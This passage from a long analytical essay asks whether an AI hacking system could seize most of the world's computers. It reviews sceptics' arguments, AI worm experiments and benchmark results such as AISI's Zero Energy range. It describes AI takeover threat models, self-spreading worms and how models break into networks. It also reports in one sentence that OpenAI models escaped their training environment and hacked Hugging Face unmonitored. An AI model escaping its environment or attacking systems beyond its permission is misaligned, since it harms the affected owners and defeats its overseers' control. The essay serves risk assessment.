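2. Serious flaws become scarcer in well-maintained programs. After owners fix what one model found, the next model finds fewer, or needs more computing power to find each one. If every new model finds as many as the last, the openings are not running out.
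3. Owners learn to fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them, so the backlog of known but unfixed flaws stops growing.
4. Rival developers match the best hacking system within months, and defenders can use systems as good as the attackers'. A system that stayed far ahead for a year or more would count against the view.
5. Attackers shift from new software to old devices, and to tricking people or stealing their passwords.

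Growing damage from AI-assisted crime would not settle much, because Hanson also expects it and Dai's argument is compatible with it. Scarcer flaws and short leads would be better evidence, since one AI can take over most computers only if it has many flaws to use that others have neither exploited nor fixed. The backlog is harder to interpret, because anyone who expects a rough transition can explain its growth by saying the transition isn't over. Carlini and colleagues give no date by which it should be over.

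## The case that finding flaws is not what limits attackers

People who hold the third view doubt that finding enough flaws would let anyone take over most of the world's computers. They think attackers already have more ways in than they use, and that an AI with unlimited exploits would still run short of other things, such as a route to each machine and time before somebody notices. Wei Dai's argument and the gradual view both largely assume that finding enough flaws would be sufficient, and differ over who would find them first.

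Whether such a shortage would stop an AI depends on its cause. If giving an attacker a thousand more skilled people for free would let the attack succeed, the limit is labour, which a capable AI could also supply. A limit that those extra people couldn't overcome is a barrier. A hacking AI is mainly a supply of cheap labour, so the third view holds only if at least some of the limits it describes are barriers.

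### What the sceptics said in 2014

One sceptic in the 2014 LessWrong thread pointed out that most computers connect to the internet through a router, and that an exploit for Windows does not work on a Cisco router, which runs different software. An attacker with only the Windows exploit could still take over machines connected directly to the internet, but botnets already controlled those, and the sceptic said they were not "most of the computers" on the internet.

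Another objection was that taking over the internet would take time. The sceptic who started the dispute compared a superhuman AI to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on communications for the American government. If the president ordered the NSA to take over the internet, it could not do so within moments, even with data and thousands of staff that a new AI would lack. An AI also could not prepare exploits for software it did not know existed, however fast it thought.

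Others replied that routers are computers too, and that Edward Snowden's leaks seemed to show the NSA holding exploits for Microsoft, Linux and Cisco products at the same time. A sceptic accepted that the agency could probably get into any connected machine it wanted, and objected only to the idea that an AI could match this in moments. But an AI would not need to be that fast, because it could build up its stock of exploits before it attacked anyone. It would probably also have copies of much common software to study. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.

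The sceptics also thought that analysing a whole operating system automatically would take too much computing to be feasible, which has since proved wrong. Others replied at the time that an attacker, unlike an auditor, doesn't have to find every way in, only one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this as an advantage for attackers, but also lists the need to get through every defence as an advantage for defenders. Both can be true, because one flaw is enough to pass any single layer of protection, but an attacker who wants the whole network has to pass every layer, and one who wants most of the world's computers has to do so in network after network.

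### Attackers who already have enough

Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, makes the current case for this view in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*. He argues that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. Phishing, stolen passwords and n-days usually suffice, so most attackers "aren't blocked by vulnerability research". He points out that people also expected chatbots, synthetic voices and deepfakes to cause a flood of fraud and misinformation. These tools are now almost free and take no skill to use, yet in his view they have led to much less of both than predicted. Using a new exploit on a real target takes more skill and equipment than using any of these tools.

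A reader disagreed, citing official American figures in which reported losses to internet crime rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Those totals do not measure how much AI contributed. In the ChinaTalk interview *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe said the FBI's evidence showed only small additional damage from AI. He said this could change, since gangs are businesses that adopt new tools at their own pace, and he saw no reason for a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt them faster than the consultancy Deloitte.

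*Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, makes a similar point about the later stages of an attack. It says that criminals mostly spread through a company's network by hand, although a simple script could probably do this on most networks. They have not written one because they already succeed often enough without it.

All this is good evidence about crime but weak evidence about a takeover. A gang that needs 40 victims a year can ignore every company that resists its usual methods, but an AI trying to hack most of the world's computers couldn't ignore them all. We also can't learn much from criminals' habits about the weakly defended organisations they have so far left alone. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will make many of these worth attacking.

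A 2026 LessWrong post also argues that newly found flaws are not the main near-term danger, though its author is still worried. Large software makers have dealt with zero-days for more than 20 years. The author thinks Microsoft, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation could patch ten or even a hundred times as often for a limited period, while using the same AI models to avoid releasing new flaws.

The author worries more about abilities that have no such remedy. One is turning a newly published patch into an exploit, which once could take months of skilled work and now takes hours. Another is using one break-in to make others. A software engineer's computer gives access to email, online accounts and code that other people use. An AI might use these to break into the computers of more than two of the engineer's friends who have similar access, then do the same from each of those computers.

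The attack's reach depends heavily on how many new engineers each captured engineer leads to. If the average is two, the twentieth round alone adds about a million people, ignoring friends in common. If precautions reduce the average to 0.8, a chain that starts with one person dies out after reaching about five in total. One commenter thought that people could fix software but not its human users. Another replied that organisations can arrange their systems so that deceiving one person gains an attacker much less. Organisations would only have to prevent enough deceptions to bring the average below one.

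The post therefore supports the claim that attackers do not depend on new flaws. But it weakens the hope that something else will hold them back, because AI reduces the effort that this kind of patient work takes.

### Reaching machines that accept no outside connections

Home routers and company firewalls normally refuse connections that start from outside, so an attacker with a perfect exploit for a laptop may be unable to connect to it directly. But the laptop opens connections all day to fetch email, web pages and updates, and an attacker can send something harmful back along them.

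People can also let an attacker in. MalwareTech notes that the Emotet botnet did not rely on software flaws to spread, yet it had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in January 2021. It sent emails in its victims' names, and later versions replied to messages that the victims had not yet answered. Writing a convincing message to one particular person used to take human effort. In an experiment with 101 people by Fred Heiding and others, the share who clicked a link was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, and 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI produced without help.

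Defenders can put similar obstacles inside a network. Segmentation restricts each machine to communicating only with those it needs, and most office computers rarely need to contact each other directly. Companies can also keep administrators' passwords in a protected area that an intruder cannot read even after taking over the machine. MalwareTech argues that no amount of speed helps an attacker steal a password it cannot reach. In *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, the security firm TrustedSec agrees that such obstacles are real, but it expects an AI to keep trying variations long after a human team would have run out of budget.

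These measures come closer to being barriers than anything else on the list. But software enforces them, so an attacker can get past them by finding a flaw in that software or a mistake in its settings. An AI with unlimited exploits would have some for firewalls too, though it would still have no route to a machine that isn't connected to anything.

### Differences between networks

Every organisation has its own mix of machines, software and careless settings, which limits a worm with a fixed set of exploits. Human experts can adapt, but only to a few networks at a time.

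In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could do the adapting. Their worm uses an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. It examines each machine it meets, works out an attack for that machine, and revises the plan if it fails. They ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices, and gave all of them common weaknesses. In seven days it gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. It used no zero-days, but by reading public advisories it exploited three flaws published after the model's training ended.

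This is strong evidence that variety is a labour problem. Cost is also less of an obstacle than it was. MalwareTech calculated that Mythos Preview cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per successful takeover of an undefended test network, enough to hire several human operators instead. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the much harder Zero Energy network typically cost a small fraction of that.

Guan and colleagues report that the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The network had 33 machines, so the worm doubled its reach about four times, or once every 30 hours. At that rate, a worm would need more than five weeks to reach a billion machines, even if all of them were as weak as those in the test. Faster models would shorten this. But every machine in the test could contact every other, and Guan and colleagues expect even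 basic network segmentation to limit the worm substantially.

### Turning access into something useful

Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* describes breaking in as one step in an attack that ends with taking something of value and profiting from it. Criminals often divide the steps between them. Saxe describes groups that write ransomware, groups that break in and sell the access, and groups that buy that access, take over the rest of the network and demand payment.

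Most of this is labour, which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues expect language models to do separately for each victim (*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, 2025). Some government operations also wait for an official to approve each target, but an AI acting for itself would not need approval.

An AI hacking machines for their computing power could use some of them immediately. Whenever Guan and colleagues' worm captured a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installed a copy of its model there, and weaker captured machines sent their queries to that copy. A security camera cannot run a large model itself, however much work an attacker puts in, which limits its value to the attacker but does not protect it from capture.

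### Staying unnoticed

More labour can make this problem worse. Defenders set up decoys, machines that exist only to reveal intruders, and an AI that tries everything will eventually touch one. The Hacker News' *why ai does not need to be innovative* (2026) warns that an attacker can lose infrastructure that took months to build through a single such mistake. Even a small risk of exposure per attempt adds up over thousands of them, just as it does in a campaign against many computing centres.

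Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the difficulty will last. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he argues that language models are good at recognising patterns, which helps defenders detect attacks, but poor at the deception that attack depends on, because they rarely invent tricks that nobody has seen. He expects this to matter most against the best-defended targets. In 2025 Chinese state hackers used Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. Most of the attacks failed, and the hackers relied almost entirely on well-known tools that a competent defender can recognise.

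That campaign shows what one group managed with a 2025 model. Maschmeyer's claim about the future rests on his belief that the weakness is built into language models. That belief looks doubtful now that two language models have taken over Zero Energy, but nobody was defending that network, so the result doesn't show whether language models can deceive an alert defender. Maschmeyer says his forecast holds only if defenders also automate, owners patch what they find, and AI developers do not move to a different kind of model that lacks these limitations.

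Saxe treats stealth as a skill that AI has not yet learned. He told ChinaTalk that models could do perhaps half of an attack's first step two years earlier, and that they can now do the whole sequence, though not very stealthily. "Maybe a year from now they will," he said. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding, so it can't show whether AI is able to attack stealthily.

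How well an attacker needs to hide also depends on how closely its victims are watching. In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Saxe says nobody at OpenAI seems to have been monitoring them. An attacker may not need to hide at all if it can finish before anyone responds, which could work within one company. But an AI that has to reason its way into each network needs days or weeks to reach most networks, so it would have to stay hidden for that long or keep spreading after it was detected.

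## What AI systems can now break into

AI companies and governments now test how well the newest models can hack every few months. Some tests give a model one program and ask it to find a flaw, or to turn a known flaw into an exploit. Others put the model on a simulated network and ask it to take control of it. The network tests are more like real attacks, but the single-program tests cover many more targets, so they better show which protections still work.

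### One program at a time

In the weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had it search individual programs for vulnerabilities. They put each program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work without intervening. They ran many copies at once on different files, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws.

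One target was OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. A thousand attempts to find flaws in it cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up a 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The attempt that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which attempt would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what the flaw cost to find. The flaw is of limited use to an attacker, who could crash machines with it but not control them.

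A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was more serious. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit within hours, without human help. The exploit gives anyone on the internet complete control of a FreeBSD server that runs a common file-sharing service. FreeBSD has protections that normally stop such exploits, but none of them happened to cover the faulty code. Carlini and colleagues say they might have dismissed the flaw as unusable from reading the code alone.

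Mythos Preview's 181 working Firefox exploits, compared with two from the earlier Opus 4.6, came from a test that used only the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would need at least one more exploit to get past that barrier in the real browser. Mythos Preview can sometimes write that exploit too, though the 181 don't include such attacks. In one case, it linked four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

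In the OSS-Fuzz tests, the model had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. It took over ten programs completely, or roughly one for every 700 tries. Another 595 tries caused crashes at the two lowest levels of severity. An attacker who cared about a particular program would try more than once, so the model could probably take over a larger share of programs than it did in these tests.

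### Where the protections held

The same tests include some failures, and two of them bear directly on a mass takeover.

The first was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Mythos Preview found a number of flaws there, many of which an attacker could trigger from another machine. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of these remote flaws into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. But when it already had an ordinary user's account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. Carlini and colleagues also gave it a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

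A worm spreads from machine to machine, so it needs exploits that work from outside. Exploits that require an account help only an attacker who has already got in some other way. In April 2026, the model was strong at attacking Linux from an existing account but had no way to break in from outside through the kernel. It could still have got in through other software on the same server, as it did with FreeBSD's file-sharing service.

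Mythos Preview's other failure involved a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart when they share a physical computer. The model found a flaw that would let a customer corrupt the monitor's memory and crash the computer, but it couldn't produce an exploit that took control. With a working exploit, an attacker could rent a cheap virtual machine and break out of it into the computer underneath, which would be a convenient way to capture computing power.

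Cases like these lead Carlini and colleagues to expect that protections will weaken if they only make an exploit tedious to write, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect protections to stay useful if they withhold something the attacker needs. Linux, for example, loads its code at a random place in memory, so an attacker who can change memory doesn't know what to change. But Mythos Preview sometimes got past this protection by using a second flaw to read where the code was. It then needed at least two flaws instead of one, which stops an attacker only while flaws are scarce.

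### Hundreds of known flaws

A company that tests its own model can choose which successes to describe. This is harder with a benchmark, which gives every model the same set of tasks. The benchmark ExploitGym consists of 898 real vulnerabilities in Linux, the JavaScript engine V8 and ordinary programs. The model gets a description of each vulnerability and has to exploit it to run its own code. Reading a secret piece of text proves that the code ran. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same period, on 120.

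Those scores of 17% and 13% need two qualifications, both from the appendix to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. ExploitGym switches off the standard protections, which makes its tasks easier than real attacks. But it also includes many flaws that could never give an attacker control. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch that perhaps 60 to 70% of the flaws could be exploited. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of the exploitable flaws, and GPT-5.5 about 21%.

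Newer models have scored much higher. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's ExploitGym score as 42.4%, which the same correction would raise to about 65%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in V8 with the standard protections on. OpenAI then rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and the score fell to 39.0%.

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The model may also have learned about the older ones in training, since security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how an exploit works. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to such accounts in a few of its Linux attempts. This hardly matters for an attacker who uses old flaws on unpatched machines, because the attacker can read the accounts too. But zero-days have no published accounts, so the lower score is the better guide to how well the model could exploit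 flaws it found itself.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests use real systems rather than isolated flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026. That was the largest improvement in the three sets of tests Irregular ran.

### How much of the jump was real

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people suspected the company of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI checked by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

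Some of the disagreement arose because people confused two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The earlier version was about as good as GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy for both models to reveal the difference.

By Epoch's measure, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by roughly four months of ordinary progress. People who hold the gradual view expect rivals to stay about that close, but their argument holds only if computer owners also fix flaws within the same few months.

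Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they were searching much harder than before. Organisations might have found as many flaws with older models if they had spent several times as much on looking.

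Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a data-transfer program that is among the most heavily checked, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

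Epoch concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear whether it was any advance in finding them. Its main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it wastes less of people's time. It raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can write an exploit to check that a flaw is real. It also judges severity well. Human experts who reviewed 198 of its reports gave exactly the same severity rating in 89% of cases.

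If Epoch is right, the jump came in writing exploits, the stage that attackers found hardest. Defenders can fix a probable flaw without proving that anyone could exploit it, but attackers can't use it until somebody writes an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then assemble them into a complete one.

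### The first simulated networks

An attack on a company takes many steps, and a model that is good at each of them may still fail to complete the whole attack. To test for this, the British institute AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

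*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one company's models.

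Scores on long chains of steps can rise very quickly, because a fairly small improvement in skill can turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps, and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time.

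The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. The attacker started with access to the network, the designers had built in a route to the goal, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

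The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on its own live network. It says it scored them from network traffic and machine logs so that a model couldn't gain points by falsely claiming success. Only Claude Mythos got all the way through the network. But Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model tools and tracks its progress, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. A poor score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a good harness for that model, and attackers can build harnesses too.

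### Zero Energy

AISI meant Zero Energy to be much harder. It spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

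The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate sections for the main office, administration and research, each with its own account system. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on the computers automatically looks for malicious programs. The models started on a machine connected to this network but had no passwords for anything on it. Their goal was to obtain a scrambled form of the research section's chief administrator password, which is enough to control the Windows machines there.

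The results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and from press accounts of its technical report.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

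With no planted route to find, the models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in any earlier range. It counts against Maschmeyer's view that models rarely invent new tricks. AISI also says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

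The jump from no successes to all successes on Zero Energy probably overstates how much the models improved, because a run that nearly finishes counts the same as one that makes no progress. FrontierCyber compared the same two generations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 226 separate challenges, and the success rate rose from 15% to 38%.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

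AISI lists many differences between its range and a real company. They don't all favour the models.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect for the attacker, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No people or AI responding to alarms | Easier |
| Setup error gave access to protected internal services | Easier |
| Windows protection for login secrets switched off | Easier |
| Updates from before September 2026 | Easier than at a company that patches quickly |
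| OpenAI's safeguards switched off | Easier than with the public version |
| Small network | Probably easier, since there is less to explore |
| No cloud services | Unclear, since the attack would take a different form |
| No real users or forgotten old machines | Harder, with nobody to trick and fewer weak spots |
| No internet connection | Harder, with no way to look things up |
| No human helper | Harder |

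The setup error, in a router, let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach the internal servers without first taking over the internet-facing machines. The test therefore shows little about whether the models could get in from outside. The rest of the result is less affected, because real attackers often get that far with a phishing email or a stolen password.

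The lack of Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps passwords out of an intruder's reach, is a more serious gap. MalwareTech thinks no amount of speed can overcome this kind of obstacle. AISI turned the feature off because it didn't work well on simulated machines, so tests on the range can't show whether he is right.

OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk. This should stop many criminals, but it would not stop somebody who stole the model or used one without safeguards.

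The absence of human defenders matters most for a mass takeover. Automatic protection on each computer could block programs it recognised, but nobody was there to investigate warnings, change passwords or disconnect machines. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a good deal of time to respond. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that attacks like these would be detectable, though this helps only if defenders react in time.

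AISI nevertheless describes its results as a minimum, since a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the results, applies them to real organisations. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security the NCSC commonly finds there. He doesn't estimate what proportion of networks this would be.

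### A test closer to the question

Nobody can work out that share from Zero Energy, because all 23 successful runs were on the same network. The runs show that the two models can reliably break into this network, but the models might not find a way into another one.

Even for a single network, a dozen runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still succeed in all 12 runs about 7% of the time. The difference between 80% and 99% matters little to an attacker who wants to break into one company, but an AI that had to take over 20 independent computing centres without a single failure would succeed in about 1% of campaigns at the lower rate and 82% at the higher.

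A better test would use many networks modelled on real organisations picked at random, including their cloud services, careless users and forgotten machines. The model would start outside each network. The organisation's usual security staff would defend it with any AI tools they normally use, without knowing when an attack was coming. The testers would record whether the model took control and how long it was before anyone noticed the attack. AISI plans to add real-time defenders to its ranges, which would provide part of this test.

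If a model attacked 100 such networks and took control of all of them, testers could be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 97%. To be equally confident that the rate was at least 99%, they would need about 300 successes in a row.

A second round could test whether warnings would stop such an attack, which Wei Dai and his critics disagree about. The model would attack the networks one after another, and the first security team to catch it would warn the others. If the success rate then fell sharply, the AI would have to break into nearly all its targets before the first alarm. If the rate barely fell, warnings would be a much weaker defence than most sceptics assume. Testers should also run this test on the networks of large data centres, which hold most of the computing power for AI, because results from ordinary companies are weak evidence of how well those networks would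 hold up.

Running 300 attacks would cost about $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Building the networks would cost far more, since AISI needed five months to build one. Testers could avoid most of that cost by using the networks of real companies that agreed to take part. Many companies already pay human experts to attack their networks, but they would have to trust an AI not to damage anything or attack machines without permission.

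## Whether the hacking system would be specialised or general

The models that took over Zero Energy are general-purpose. The original worry was about a narrower system that is extremely good at hacking and can do little else. Such a system could arrive long before an AI that can do everything people do, just as chess programs did, so the world might be unprepared for it.

A narrow hacking system could use captured computers to capture more, but it could not use them to design a better AI, just as a chess program that took over a data centre could only use it to play better chess. To design a better AI, the hacking system's owner would need a second system that was good at AI research.

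### Machines that could only hunt for flaws

The first automatic tools for finding software flaws were narrow. Fuzzers, which run programs on random inputs, are fast but bad at guessing exact values. Suppose a program reaches its faulty code only if a number in the input, multiplied by 3 and increased by 7, equals 3,001,000. If the number has about four billion possible values, a fuzzer needs about four billion random guesses on average.

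Symbolic execution avoids the guessing. It replaces the number with an unknown, x, follows the program's instructions, and records the condition that x must meet to reach the faulty code. Here the condition is 3x + 7 = 3,001,000. A constraint solver, a program that finds values to satisfy such conditions, then returns 1,000,331 almost immediately.

Checking every path through a program is difficult because each yes-or-no choice can double the number of paths, so 40 choices can produce about a trillion. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), fuzzing works on large programs but can miss paths, while symbolic execution is precise but doesn't scale. Many researchers therefore combine the two.

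DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested such combinations in its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), where machines competed to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. As Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *ATLANTIS*, the targets were simplified programs in a controlled setting. These machines came closest to the original worry, because they went through the whole cycle from flaw to exploit and did nothing else. But they would have failed on a real office network, where an intruder also has to find passwords, make sense of documents and deal with unfamiliar software.

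### Joining the old tools to language models

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source programs. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152.

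All the finalists combined fuzzing with language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested what the parts could do separately. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which often accept only inputs in a strict format. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to the language models. A model can read the code, work out what format the program expects, and write a valid input.

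Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming assistant, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws and asked it to repair them. It repaired 33 correctly. Another 20 of its patches passed every automatic test, but experts found them wrong, usually because they stopped the crash without removing its cause. So 38% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong, compared with 16 to 21% for the two top-scoring systems in the contest. The more accurate systems generally checked their patches more thoroughly, for example by trying several attacks on each.

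Much of the difference in scores came from reliability rather than skill at security. Some systems broke down partway through, probably because one program's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a fuzzer and a simple repair agent would have reached the top three if they had run reliably. The systems had to produce crashes and patches, not exploits, so the contest is better evidence about defence than attack.

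### Specialised and general agents on the same tasks

XBOW's web-hacking agent is a well-known specialised attacker that topped HackerOne's American leaderboard in 2025. The company also published 104 practice websites, each containing a secret that an attacker can read only by exploiting a flaw. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) used these sites to measure how much a specialised harness adds when the model stays the same.

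With GPT-5, OpenAI's general programming assistant Codex solved 67.3% of the 104 test sites on an average pass, while a specialised system called MAPTA had scored 76.9%. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 79.8%, while the specialised PentestGPT V2 had scored 85.0%. The specialised harnesses therefore added about 10 and 5 percentage points. Upgrading Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 added 25 points, bringing its score to 92.3%. GPT-5.5 had a larger budget, but it solved 89 of the sites within GPT-5's limit of 75 cents per site. Newer models may also have seen discussions of these public tests in training, which would exaggerate the gain.

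Detailed security instructions did not replace a harness. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 sites on each of two passes with its normal instructions, but between 58 and 68 with two sets of instructions written for hacking.

By late 2025, one general assistant, unmodified Claude Code, had outperformed every earlier specialised system tested in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025). The paper's own specialised system, CheckMate, did better still by combining language-model agents with classical planning, an older method of working out a sequence of steps towards a goal. Codex and Google's assistant, running other models of the time, never got much beyond scanning the target, so a general design is evidently not enough without a capable model.

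Specialisation made a larger difference in Windows, which Microsoft publishes as machine code without the source code. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) introduced an agent called SLYP and compared it with Codex and Claude Code on 20 Windows components containing 64 flawed functions. The agents had to find these functions, then prove 40 cases by writing programs that crashed the components.

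| Task and model | General agent | General agent with SLYP's tools | SLYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 64 flawed functions, GPT-5.4 | 61 | 64 | 64 |
| Finding 64 flawed functions, Opus 4.6 | 49 | 62 | 64 |
| Proving 40 cases, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Proving 40 cases, Opus 4.6 | 0 | 26 | 27 |

SLYP's advantage over the general agents came mostly from tools that any agent could use. The general agents scored zero when they had no way to run their attempts on a Windows machine, but each proved 13 cases when Lee and colleagues gave them only that ability. SLYP's other tools, which let an agent look up how to start each component and follow its code, accounted for most of the remaining gap. Without its tools, SLYP proved only one or two cases.

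Tools did not make up for a weak model, though. SLYP proved only 5 of the 40 cases when it ran on Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. But even with that model, it found 42 flawed functions, more than an older kind of specialised tool that follows fixed rules. That kind found at most 35 and raised 216 false alarms in doing so.

Bajaj and colleagues used general models on a wider range of targets, including Linux, Apple's operating systems, Windows drivers and web applications. In one case, the code-analysis program that the model was supposed to use was accidentally not running, so the model switched to a simpler tool and still found flaws. The Cyber Grand Challenge machines had no comparable way to improvise.

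But expertise still mattered. Bajaj and colleagues' agent spent two days failing to get past a Linux protection, and finished the exploit only after a human expert suggested using an unrelated part of the system. The agent used Opus 4.6, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its failure shows where general models struggled in early 2026 but doesn't show a permanent limit.

The evidence on whole networks is thinner. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six general agents on eight simulated company networks, and the best completed 32% of the tasks. It tested PentestGPT V2 only on hard cases that every general agent had failed, and PentestGPT V2 failed too. In one such case, the general agents took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the passwords they needed next. PentestGPT V2 had the same weakness. Liu and colleagues did not run it on the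 easier cases, so their test cannot show whether specialised or general agents are better overall.

### Small models and the problem of where to look

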